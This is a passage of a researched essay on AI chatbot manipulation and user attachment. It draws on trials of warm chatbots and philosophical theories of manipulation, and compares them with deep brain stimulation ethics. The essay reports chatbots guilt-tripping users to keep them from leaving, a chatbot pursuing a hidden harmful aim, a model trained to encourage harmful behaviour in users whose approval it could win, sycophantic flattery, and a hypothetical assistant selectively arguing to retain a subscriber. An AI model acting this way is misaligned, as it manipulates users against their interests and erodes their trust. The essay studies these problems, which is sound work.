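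The warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than the cold ones, but the benefit shrank over the month. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Participants did not find the warm versions more helpful.

If flattery wears off as warmth did in this trial, OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction would weaken the incentive to flatter but not remove it. But flattery may not work the same way as warmth, and a month may be too short to tell.

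The warm versions became less appealing over time, but participants grew more attached to them. People felt about 6 points sadder when conversations with a warm version ended, and this sadness increased over the month. By the end, those who had used a warm version were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial interest. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to demonstrating a preference shift. The change seems to require repeated contact, because a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation showed no clear effect a month later.

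The last measurement came at the end of the four weeks, so it is not clear whether the new interest lasted. Researchers could test this in a longer trial by ending people's access and questioning them again after a break.

Kirk and colleagues compare their results with research on addiction, in which people may keep wanting something they like less and less. In about 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot grew while liking for it fell. The researchers estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discussed personal matters.

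The comparison with addiction seems premature. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people may be sad to lose a pleasant routine without craving it. A larger group, 45%, came to like the chatbot more as their sadness at parting grew, as might also happen in an ordinary friendship. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but those who had used warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those who had used cold ones.

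Participants came to want more AI companionship, which might still be a good thing if it improved their lives, but the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health as assessed by standard questionnaires. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a substantial average benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely.

The choice of topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics, even though they had initially found their conversations more engaging. Compared with the people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics seemed to have benefited slightly, while personal conversations seemed to have had no effect. This comparison is only suggestive because the researchers did not randomly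 assign people between the two trials.

Memory had less effect than research on personalised replies might suggest. Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this did not make it more likeable or affect their wellbeing. Memory moved ratings of the chatbot about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", while a warm manner moved them 14 points. Perhaps four weeks of short conversations gave the model too little to remember. Warmth may also make people feel known, since participants thought the warm versions were more personalised even when they had no memory.

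Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting, and the most relationship-seeking version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little below the setting that produced the most attachment, so these results may apply to ordinary assistants as well as companion apps.

The other long trial, by MIT and OpenAI, measured dependence more directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial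 had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year might explain both changes. Emotional dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale after the first week.

In a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers adjusted for how lonely or dependent each person was at the start, but participants chose how long to talk, so some may have used the chatbot more because their month was going badly.

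For a given amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed, so the comparisons between the voices and text do not support the view that a more human manner creates more dependence. But people with the engaging voice also spent longer with the chatbot, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, and the voice may have caused this. If so, comparing people who spent equal amounts of time leaves out part of the voice's effect.

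The two trials also seem to disagree about personal conversations. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people given personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. In the British trial, personal topics raised reliance by almost 9 points compared with politics. The trials used different comparison groups and measured different things. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, and a person can do that without being upset when the chatbot is unavailable.

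### Lonely and distressed users

Small average effects could hide large ones, good or bad, in a few people. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work, also led by De Freitas, in which AI companions relieved loneliness because users felt heard. An app might therefore help a lonely person and still use guilt to stop her from leaving. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots can reduce suicidal thoughts, but also lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users.

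The experiments provide little evidence of how common either outcome is, because researchers protected the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental health condition, and Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm. Use was also light. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged only 28. Neither long trial provides a basis for predicting what happens to someone who talks to a companion for several hours every night.

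Random assignment also gives a chatbot to many people who would not have looked for one. In the survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. If chatbots mainly help lonely people, or mainly harm people already attached to them, averages across the whole population will understate the effect on those groups.

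Studies of people who already use chatbots can't easily show whether chatbots cause loneliness, because loneliness may have led people to use them. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial who had used companion apps before ended the month more dependent than others. The apps may have made them more prone to dependence, or they may have tried the apps because they form such attachments easily. To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit heavy users of companion apps and ask half of them, chosen at random, to stop for a month.

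## Whether hidden or non-rational influence is what makes manipulation

The experiments on chatbot users tested guilt trips, hidden aims and plain agreement. Whether all three count as manipulation depends on what makes an influence manipulative. Two common answers are that it bypasses a person's reasoning and that it is hidden. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a hard test for both, because it works through electrical pulses rather than reasons and the patient may not feel them.

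### Getting around reason

Subliminal advertising would be a clear case of manipulation if it worked as people imagine. A message too brief to notice would make someone buy a drink without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses this example to explain the appeal of defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but adds that such methods are almost certainly much weaker than their reputation suggests. Guilt trips and nagging work differently, because the manipulator relies on the victim thinking about what to do.

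*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The plan works only if the voters reason that he is like them and that this counts in his favour. One could reply that the candidate makes their reasoning go wrong without bypassing it. This weaker claim also covers officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law.

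In another of Gorin's examples, which is harder to explain away, a severely depressed patient struggles to make a decision that her own considered judgement supports, so her doctor presents the figures in the way most likely to help her make it. Many people react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same. The doctor exploits this bias, but doing so helps the patient act on her own values. Gorin thinks that the doctor manipulates her and does nothing wrong. Someone who reserves the word "manipulation" for influence that wrongs a person will say that the doctor does not manipulate her. On either definition, exploiting a bias is not always wrong.

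Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would make the definition far too broad. For instance, people dress up for job interviews, although one smart outfit is weak evidence of what they are like from day to day.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) bypasses reason more completely than any advertisement. If the pulse lifts a patient's mood, it does so whether or not she has anything to be happy about. With her consent this is treatment, so bypassing reason can't be enough to make an influence manipulative. But suppose a surgeon implanting electrodes for epilepsy secretly adds a setting that lifts the patient's mood. The surgeon has wronged the patient, even though the pulse is the same and the patient may well feel better.

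### Hidden influence

The surgeon's secrecy suggests the other common answer, that manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it this way, and adds that a manipulator influences someone's decisions intentionally, by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their choice.

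Online advertising provides the best cases for the view that hidden influence is what makes manipulation. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, insecure or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. A girl who saw a diet advertisement when she felt insecure would know that it was an advertisement, but not why it had appeared then.

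This account can explain why the San Francisco patient's DBS was not manipulation, even though she could not feel the bursts of stimulation. She had agreed to them and could ask the researchers about them, so they were not hidden in the sense that Susser and colleagues mean. They also did not exploit a weakness in how she made decisions.

Open pressure is a bigger problem for Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is hidden influence. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about the aim, and an assistant that answers every goodnight with a guilt-inducing line is nearly as obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator in such cases is usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. They argue that once the target notices the influence, she can take it into account like any other.

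Noticing an influence often removes its force, but not always. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot described grabbing people's arms as they tried to leave. This was hard to miss, yet it still kept them from leaving for a while.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* also treats covertness as probably necessary for manipulation. It argues that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she does not. But neither description fits the influence on the woman whose assistant makes her feel guilty for going to bed. She knows what the assistant is doing and dislikes it, but it has not threatened her or removed any of her options, and she could close the app.

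Influence does seem to owe much of its effect to secrecy. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some participants saw warnings that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and the aims these might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants who saw no warnings. The warnings also explained how the tactics could do harm, so the result does not isolate the effect of knowing about the tactics. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier work in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

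### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares belief, desire and emotion to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

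In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about layoffs at work. When she and her partner Jack discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of her job so that she will be too anxious to hold out against him. His reminder may be true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. An assistant that remembers past conversations could do the same with a worry that a user mentioned weeks earlier.

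For Noggle, whether an influence is manipulative depends on its direction, whatever the method. This explains why deep brain stimulation for depression can be treatment. Similarly, he calls it therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about what there is reason to do, although a manipulator could use the same technique.

The ideal settings, however, are the ones the influencer believes are ideal. Noggle chose this standard partly so that people can tell whether they are manipulating someone, just as they can tell whether they are lying. He accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. By the same reasoning, the surgeon who secretly lifts his patient's mood is not manipulating him if he thinks the patient ought to be happier, and neither is a company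 that sincerely believes everyone would be better off with an artificial friend. Noggle can condemn both on other grounds, but his account of manipulation leaves out much of what worries people about AI.

In a 2025 book, Noggle defends the broader view, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation induces mistakes. On this view, pressure does so by getting people to act against their better judgement. That describes the woman who still thinks she should go to bed but stays because she feels guilty. The view is less convincing for a father who buys the phone because, after a week of nagging, peace is worth the price.

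Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. His account covers both lies and guilt trips, and it fits the model that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users whose approval it could win that way. But people sometimes want others to play on their weaknesses. A man who hates losing money might set up an app to fine him whenever he smokes. The app exploits his dislike of losses at his request, and helps him do what he set out to do.

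### An assistant that says only what is true

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant whether to cancel her subscription to it. The assistant tells her that she would lose her saved notes, that it helped her prepare for a successful job interview, and that rejoining later would cost more. All of this is true and relevant, but the assistant picked these points because customers like her tend to stay after hearing them.

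If it leaves out that she has hardly used the service since spring, Noggle's account applies, because he counts deliberately omitting relevant facts as leading someone astray. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives a similar example, in which someone tries to keep a person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. But if the reasons to stay outweigh all the reasons to leave, then she has good reasons to stay and stays because of them.

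Gorin thinks that influencing someone through sound advice and arguments can still be manipulative. In one of his cases, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will trust him. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The advice served her well and she had good reason to trust him, but if she later read about the plan in his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her.

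*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. If so, researchers who say that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy need evidence beyond the manipulation itself.

Michael Klenk offers an explanation of what is wrong in such cases. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they don't care whether their method reveals reasons for the other person to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. The subscription assistant does give the woman reasons, but only because reasons happen to work on her. If a picture of a sad robot had worked better, it would have used that. She will probably assume it mentioned these points because they bear on her question, but it would have argued for staying even if she had every reason to cancel.

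Susser and colleagues could answer that Gorin's liar and the subscription assistant both hide what they are doing. If the assistant first told the woman that the company had selected these points to keep her as a customer, she could treat them like any other sales pitch. That seems right, so secrecy matters more here than with guilt trips, which can work even when nothing is hidden.

Klenk's account is too broad as it stands. A man who takes his sister to the seaside to cheer her up is not showing her a reason to be cheerful, and he probably hasn't considered whether he is doing so. Deep brain stimulation doesn't show the patient reasons either. Her reasons mattered earlier, when she decided to have the treatment.

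### Direct and indirect influence

Some philosophers see a moral difference between DBS, which acts directly on the brain, and conversation, which does not. Bublitz and Merkel, who defend a right to mental self-determination, argue that people have most control over influences that reach them through the senses, especially those they are conscious of. People can think about what they hear, doubt it and reject it. A direct change to the brain gives them no such opportunity, so Bublitz and Merkel consider it worse, other things being equal.

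Neil Levy's parity argument starts from how much people's thinking already depends on things outside their heads, such as notebooks and phones. Levy argues that if altering someone's surroundings affects her mind in the same way as altering her brain, the same objections apply to both, and involving the brain is not by itself a further objection.

Levy seems to be right that the route by which an influence reaches the mind does not matter in itself. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve with electrical pulses, but a woman who hears an argument through one can weigh it as well as anybody else. Background music in a shop arrives through the ears, yet it often influences customers without their ever considering it. Bublitz and Merkel have a good reason to worry about direct intervention, but it applies to any influence that people have no chance to evaluate.

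On Bublitz and Merkel's view, conversation is safer than stimulation, but only to the extent that the user can evaluate what is affecting her. She can assess an argument for going to bed, but it is harder to assess how a warm manner affects her over 20 sessions, or how it affects her that the assistant never raises certain subjects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to warm versions of a chatbot without finding them more helpful.

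On Levy's view, if a manner of speaking changed people as much as a stimulator does, it would need an equally good justification. So far, no effect in the chatbot trials comes close to the sudden end of Helmut Dubiel's depression. However, most chatbot users, unlike DBS patients, have no clinicians watching for unwanted changes.

### Manipulation without intent

Susser and colleagues make intention part of their definition of manipulation, and so does Noggle in his 1996 paper. Noggle also requires the manipulator to have a view about which beliefs, desires and emotions would be ideal for the other person. A model that learned from its reward to say goodnight in ways that make users feel guilty may have no such view.

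*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* separates four features that a definition might include, and finds difficulties with each.

| Feature | What it means for an AI system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user raises the system's reward in training | The system may never learn to act on the incentive |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned the influence to serve some objective | Researchers do not agree on how to measure this |
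| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Few users understand how any AI system works, so almost everything might count |
| Harm | The influence leaves the user worse off | Someone has to decide which changes are bad |

Intent in this sense does not require consciousness. One possible test is whether a system changes its behaviour to keep its influence. If guilt stopped delaying users and the assistant switched to flattery, that would suggest it had been using guilt for its effect. The drawback of leaving intent out is that a system that tried a harmful reply once, by chance, during training could count as manipulative. A system can also learn manipulative behaviour without being rewarded for it, by imitating manipulative characters in novels and other training text.

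Human manipulators do not always have a clear intention either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem meant to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only an aim to get someone to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it.

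An assistant trained for engagement comes close to Baron's description, if "aim" can refer to what training has selected for. Some philosophers prefer to say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense. The choice of word matters less than who is responsible, and with present systems the developer is more plausibly responsible than the model. One option in the encyclopedia is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. On that view, OpenAI's lack of a release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o counts against the company, even though nobody there set out to flatter people.

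### Whose interests the influence serves

Shen and colleagues based their experiment on a taxonomy called PUPPET, in which they identify manipulation before judging whether it is wrong. To identify it, they consider how far the system hides its aim, whether it exploits emotional, social or cognitive weaknesses, and how closely it tailors the influence to the individual. An influence can be manipulation without having all these features. To judge whether it is wrong, they ask whether it benefits the user or serves a competing interest. Manipulation can be worse when the user is vulnerable, the result is hard to reverse, or there is an imbalance of power.

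PUPPET gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that she is lonely. A chatbot with the hidden aim of making her dependent might mention that she is introverted and offer to be the one place she can turn to. One with a benevolent aim might offer support that leaves her free to look elsewhere. Like Gorin, PUPPET allows for benevolent manipulation, which a definition that requires harm would rule out.

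It is often easier to find out whose interests an influence serves than what a system intends. An investigator can check, for example, whether a company earns more from longer conversations. But knowing whose interests an influence serves does not settle whether it is manipulative. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a guilt trip to stop her. The friend serves her interests and supports her own decision, yet it would have been better to help her without the guilt trip. Conversely, an assistant that openly recommends its maker's product after a fair comparison serves the company without manipulating anyone.

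The question can also be hard to answer. For the novelist who came to prefer praise to criticism, the answer depends on whether her old or new preferences define her interests.

### Reasons and permission

DBS is acceptable if the patient consents to it, even though it gives her no reasons. The subscription assistant can still be suspect when it influences a customer only by giving good reasons. This is probably because an influence should be guided by the person's own reasons, which can happen in two ways. An adviser can raise a point because it bears on the person's decision, and would say something different if the facts were different. Or the person can agree in advance, for her own reasons, to an influence that offers her none, as the DBS patient and the smoker with the app both do.

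In the guilt-inducing goodnight, the assistant's show of sadness is a poor reason to stay up, and the user never asked for help staying up. Patient X consented, but to a different kind of stimulation from the one that made her euphoric. Secrecy matters on this view because people can't refuse or make allowances for an influence they don't know about.

It also matters who chose the system's manner. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish customisation, in which users specify how a robot behaves, from changes the robot initiates. They think how control is divided between user and robot affects the potential for manipulation. A runner has agreed to a stern coach if she asked for one, but not if her app became stern after detecting that sternness keeps her subscribed.

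Everyday kindness is the main difficulty for this view, because the man who took his sister to the seaside neither gave her reasons to be cheerful nor asked permission to cheer her up. Shlomo Cohen, who doubts that manipulation has a strict definition, suggests part of an answer. He thinks influences can be more or less manipulative, depending partly on how far they depart from what people expect in the situation. A sister expects her brother to try to cheer her up, and a customer expects a salesman to present his product favorably. Expectations of AI assistants are less settled. Some people want a tool and others a friend, so a warm reply that one user welcomes may seem intrusive to another.

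## Who chooses the target, and whose judgement counts after the user has changed

A patient can have her own reasons for agreeing to deep brain stimulation (DBS), even though the stimulation itself affects her without giving her reasons. But DBS may also change what she would agree to, and her doctors then have to decide whether to follow her earlier judgement or her current one. The patient and her doctor may also want different things from the device.

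### How happy a patient should be

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When the battery powering them needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts, and the man rated his happiness and anxiety at each one from 1 to 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, the ecstasy was "a bit too much" and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men agreed on 3 volts, which left him close to normal on both measures and would not drain the battery too quickly.

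The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up. He felt fine but thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for natural changes of mood. The man gave in, but he soon stopped coming to check-ups.

Synofzik later discussed the case in a paper with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins. They argued that doctors need not raise stimulation beyond established therapeutic levels on request, just as patients don't choose their pacemaker settings. That comparison is weak, because patients know far more about their moods than about their heart rhythms. The paper's other arguments are better: nobody had shown that the extra happiness would benefit the patient, a small change in settings can turn a good mood into mania, and the treatment is expensive. The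 three doctors saw nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to become happier.

The man made his request at 3 volts, when his mood was roughly normal, so it is hard to dismiss as the product of euphoria. But he had experienced 4 volts the day before, and might not have asked for more if he hadn't.

Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who pioneered DBS for OCD, received a similar request from a young woman. Her compulsions had not diminished after the operation, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy and begged him to leave it there. Denys told her his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off. He feared doctors would otherwise be "trading happiness" instead of relieving suffering.

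The ethicist Maartje Schermer thinks stopping was probably justified, but she is not fully convinced by Denys's argument. Whether medicine should promote happiness depends partly on what health is. If health means normal functioning, the setting did not improve the woman's health. If it means being able to reach one's vital goals, as Lennart Nordenfelt holds, and happiness is one of hers, the setting may have made her healthier.

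Schermer doubts that the woman was better off. She adopts L. W. Sumner's view that well-being is satisfaction with one's life, provided that one knows the facts about it and judges it by one's own values. A woman who felt wonderful but was as incapacitated by her compulsions as before would probably conclude, on reflection, that her life had not improved much. But Schermer accepts that the woman might prefer artificial happiness to being both disabled and miserable, and that her life was better with the stimulation if she was well informed and still judged it to be better.

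Even so, Schermer does not think that Denys had to comply. Respect for autonomy lets patients refuse treatment, but does not entitle them to any treatment they want. This is a good reason to allow a doctor to refuse, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor or the patient was right about what was good for her. It also depends on the doctor having a professional duty apart from pleasing the patient. Synofzik could refuse and lose a patient, but a company may lose customers if its assistant refuses what they enjoy, so its refusals are harder to rely on.

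Doctors also disagree about the target itself. Helen Mayberg, who helped develop DBS for depression, regards the illness as an active mental pain. She told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and leaves the rest to them. Schlaepfer thinks the central symptom is an inability to feel pleasure, and he stimulates the reward system to restore that ability. Mayberg's target has a natural stopping point, when the pain is gone, but Schlaepfer's requires somebody to decide how much pleasure is enough.

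Giving the patient the controls does not solve this problem. Nautilus also recounts a 1986 case in which an American woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus and a device to stimulate it. She discovered that the stimulation was erotic, and over two years she came to spend whole days on it. She lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and developed a sore on the finger that adjusted the current. Her family eventually pressed her to get help. She had chosen every dose herself, but it is doubtful that she was living by her own values.

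### A choice made while lucid

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after his operation, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight returned, but his movement worsened so much that he was bedridden. They could find no setting that avoided both problems.

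He could therefore live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. His doctors judged him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose the ward, so they had him legally committed.

His decision carries more weight than a request made under stimulation, because he made it while lucid and knew both conditions from experience. But his position was not neutral either, since he was bedridden when he chose, which may have made movement seem more important and sanity less so. He was also choosing a state in which he would be unable to reconsider. If he had begged to leave the ward a month later, his doctors would have had to choose between his lucid decision and his manic one.

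### Approval after the change

A patient may approve of a change because it was good for her, or because it altered how she judges it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of patients would approve of a good change and, because the treatment also makes them cheerful, 80% would approve of a bad one. Approval then multiplies the odds that the change was good by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. An objection doubles the odds that the change was bad, since 20% of patients would object to a bad change and 10% to a good one. Whenever a treatment makes people approve of almost anything, their complaints are more informative than their praise, and the same is true of an assistant that makes its users easier to please.

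Synofzik and Schlaepfer had earlier argued that the decisive ethical question about a personality change is whether the patient considers it good or bad. De Haan and colleagues reply that this test fails when stimulation makes the patient's perspective unreliable, as in hypomania. The earlier argument is also somewhat at odds with Synofzik's refusal of a request for a higher setting, though such a request is not quite the same as a judgement about a change that has already happened.

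Asking beforehand also has problems, since the patient may be ill and does not yet know what the change will be like. Philosophers disagree about which judgement should count. Schermer follows David DeGrazia, and Bublitz and Merkel, in favouring the patient's judgement after the change, provided that she identifies with her new traits, understands how she acquired them and approves of that process. Merkel and other colleagues had previously required approval before the change. If the later judgement counts, the happy woman's request could be autonomous, as long as she could still reason properly and knew that the stimulation was causing her happiness.

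### Altered traits and altered values

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) can change people's behaviour without changing how they evaluate it. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's who became hypersexual after DBS and insisted on sex with his partner. Once satisfied, he returned to his "normal self" and realised that he had unwanted urges he could not control. The hypersexuality was bad for him and probably for his partner, but it still conflicted with his values. He could therefore judge for himself whether better movement was worth the urges, although his partner's interests mattered too.

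The case would be different if he had come to see nothing wrong with his behaviour. Pugh and colleagues think that doctors should worry most about changes to a patient's values, because the patient uses those values to decide about treatment. In their example, DBS has made a patient apathetic, and she wants to continue because she no longer cares about the apathy. Her wish should count for much less, especially if she wants something else when the stimulation is off.

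Apathy is an awkward example, though, because Pugh and colleagues describe it as a failure to be moved to express or act on one's values, which suggests that the values may still be there. If she would still say that her children matter most, but cannot be bothered to phone them, she has changed less than someone who has stopped believing it. A doctor would need to ask both what she values and whether she feels moved to act on it. When the doctor asks also matters, because the hypersexual man saw his behaviour clearly once the urge had passed and might have defended it an hour earlier.

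The distinction between changing a user's habits and changing his judgement also applies to AI assistants. A man who talks to a companion app until three in the morning and hates himself for it has acquired a bad habit, but he can still judge it. If he has come to think that friendships with people are a waste of time, his judgement of the app may have changed too.

### Endorsing one's desires

Harry Frankfurt bases his account of autonomy on the fact that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, so when he takes it, he is not doing what he really wants. Pugh compares the hypersexual man to this addict. On Frankfurt's view, people are free when they act on desires they identify with, and he later added that they must identify with them wholeheartedly.

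This approach works well for unwanted traits but poorly when the standards a person judges by have changed. The man who no longer objects to his hypersexuality resembles an addict who is glad to be addicted, and he may identify with his urges completely. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that if a person is unsure which of her desires are authentic, it helps little to tell her that any desire she wholeheartedly endorses is authentic. She needs to know whether the reflection behind her endorsement is authentic. DeGrazia adds that the endorsement must not result mainly from influences she would find alienating if she reflected on them carefully, but that test also relies on her present judgement.

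Wholehearted endorsement may also be too strict a requirement. Goddard, in *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the "Lens of Agency"*, reports the criticism that accounts that require it treat inner conflict as contrary to autonomy, although such conflict is an ordinary part of life. A woman who is relieved to have lost her compulsions but misses being so careful may understand her situation better than someone with no doubts.

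### The history of a desire

John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by how it came about. In his early work, he holds that it is her own if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. He also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect and that she is not deceiving herself. In later work, he asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on its history.

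This is an improvement, because what someone wants can change without changing her view of how people should influence her. The novelist whom an assistant flattered until she preferred praise might still be angry to learn that it did so to get higher ratings from her. We could miss that objection if we only checked whether she was satisfied with the praise, but might discover it by telling her honestly what happened. Christman's view also allows for DBS, since a patient who wanted the electrodes to change her mood would not have resisted the change.

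But the person reflecting on the history has already been through it. If the influence also changed her attitude to flattery, she may not object when she hears the explanation. The condition about impaired reflection would exclude a manic patient, but probably not someone who reasons normally from values that an assistant has gradually changed.

To avoid relying on a person's judgement at a single moment, Pugh and colleagues appeal to her true self, which they think consists of values and rational beliefs that fit together and tend to last. A radical change can be authentic if it makes sense to her in light of values she already holds. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts show Scrooge that he will die alone and despised if he remains a miser. This persuades him because he already didn't want to end up that way. Pugh and colleagues compare such a change to rebuilding a raft at sea,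 where you can replace any plank, but only while standing on others.

A patient's consent can provide the same kind of connection, much as Baylis argued. A woman with anorexia who has deep brain stimulation to stop wanting to be thin therefore differs from the hypersexual man, because his urges had no basis in his values.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, Pugh and colleagues admit that a person may have two sets of values, each coherent, and no other values by which to choose between them. Second, an assistant might lead someone from one opinion to another in small steps, each of which makes sense to her at the time, towards a conclusion that suits the company. She could explain why she took each step without knowing that the assistant had chosen them.

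Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences describes another way a preference's history can make it suspect. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster thinks a preference like this is not autonomous if it adjusted to the available options without the person intending or noticing it. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want what one can have. A lonely man who finds it hard to make friends may come to think human company is overrated, without noticing that he thinks so because an artificial companion is always available. One check is whether he still thinks so after an old friend invites him to dinner.

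Adaptation is not always a mistake, however. Schermer argues that goals people have adjusted to an illness can still be their own, and that a stricter standard would demand too much. A runner who loses a leg and takes up chess may have lost no autonomy, even if she barely noticed her interests shifting. Elster's account is also less relevant to most cases of deep brain stimulation, because the patient's preferences change in response to the stimulation rather than to a lack of options.

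### Asking other people

Relational theories hold that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships. Goddard argues that we should ask whether DBS fosters or hinders the abilities a patient needs to govern her own life, and that it is a mistake to ask whether it threatens her identity. She exercises those abilities, on his account, as a person with a body and among other people. In *Neurotechnologies, relational autonomy, and authenticity*, Walker and Mackenzie similarly treat authenticity as a condition of self-governance, and allow that it can involve acknowledging something about oneself without endorsing it. A man might acknowledge that his quick temper is his own without being glad of it.

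Assessing a person's abilities is a promising approach, because one can often do it without deciding which preferences are right. Whatever a daughter thinks of her father's new opinions, she might notice that he used to consider objections and now walks out of the room. The manic Parkinson's patient had clearly lost such abilities. The German man who wanted to be a little happier apparently had not, since he listened to Synofzik's reasons and agreed to go home.

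Relying on other people's judgement becomes more dangerous when they decide which values are really the patient's. Pugh cites psychological research in which people tend to identify someone's true self with whatever they themselves consider good. A wife who says her husband is no longer himself may therefore mean, in part, that she preferred him before. If her view settles the matter, his decision counts as autonomous only when she approves of it.

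Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggest a rule for patients whose values are unstable. If only one of a patient's two sets of values falls within the range that people widely regard as reasonable, this gives some reason to think that set expresses the patient's true self. Pugh and colleagues reply that this risks paternalism "via the back door", because it presents other people's view of what is good for the patient as the patient's own will. They cite John Stuart Mill's argument that a person's own way of life can be best for him because it is his own. In their view, even a woman with long-standing anorexia may authentically value being thin if she has built a coherent set of values around it.

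That conclusion is hard to accept when the illness can kill her, but it does not require doctors to leave her alone. They can say openly that they are overriding her wishes to save her life, without claiming that she secretly agrees. Relatives are probably most useful as witnesses. The families of the two hypomanic Parkinson's patients, for instance, could report harmful behaviour without defining the patients' values.

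### Choosing for a later self

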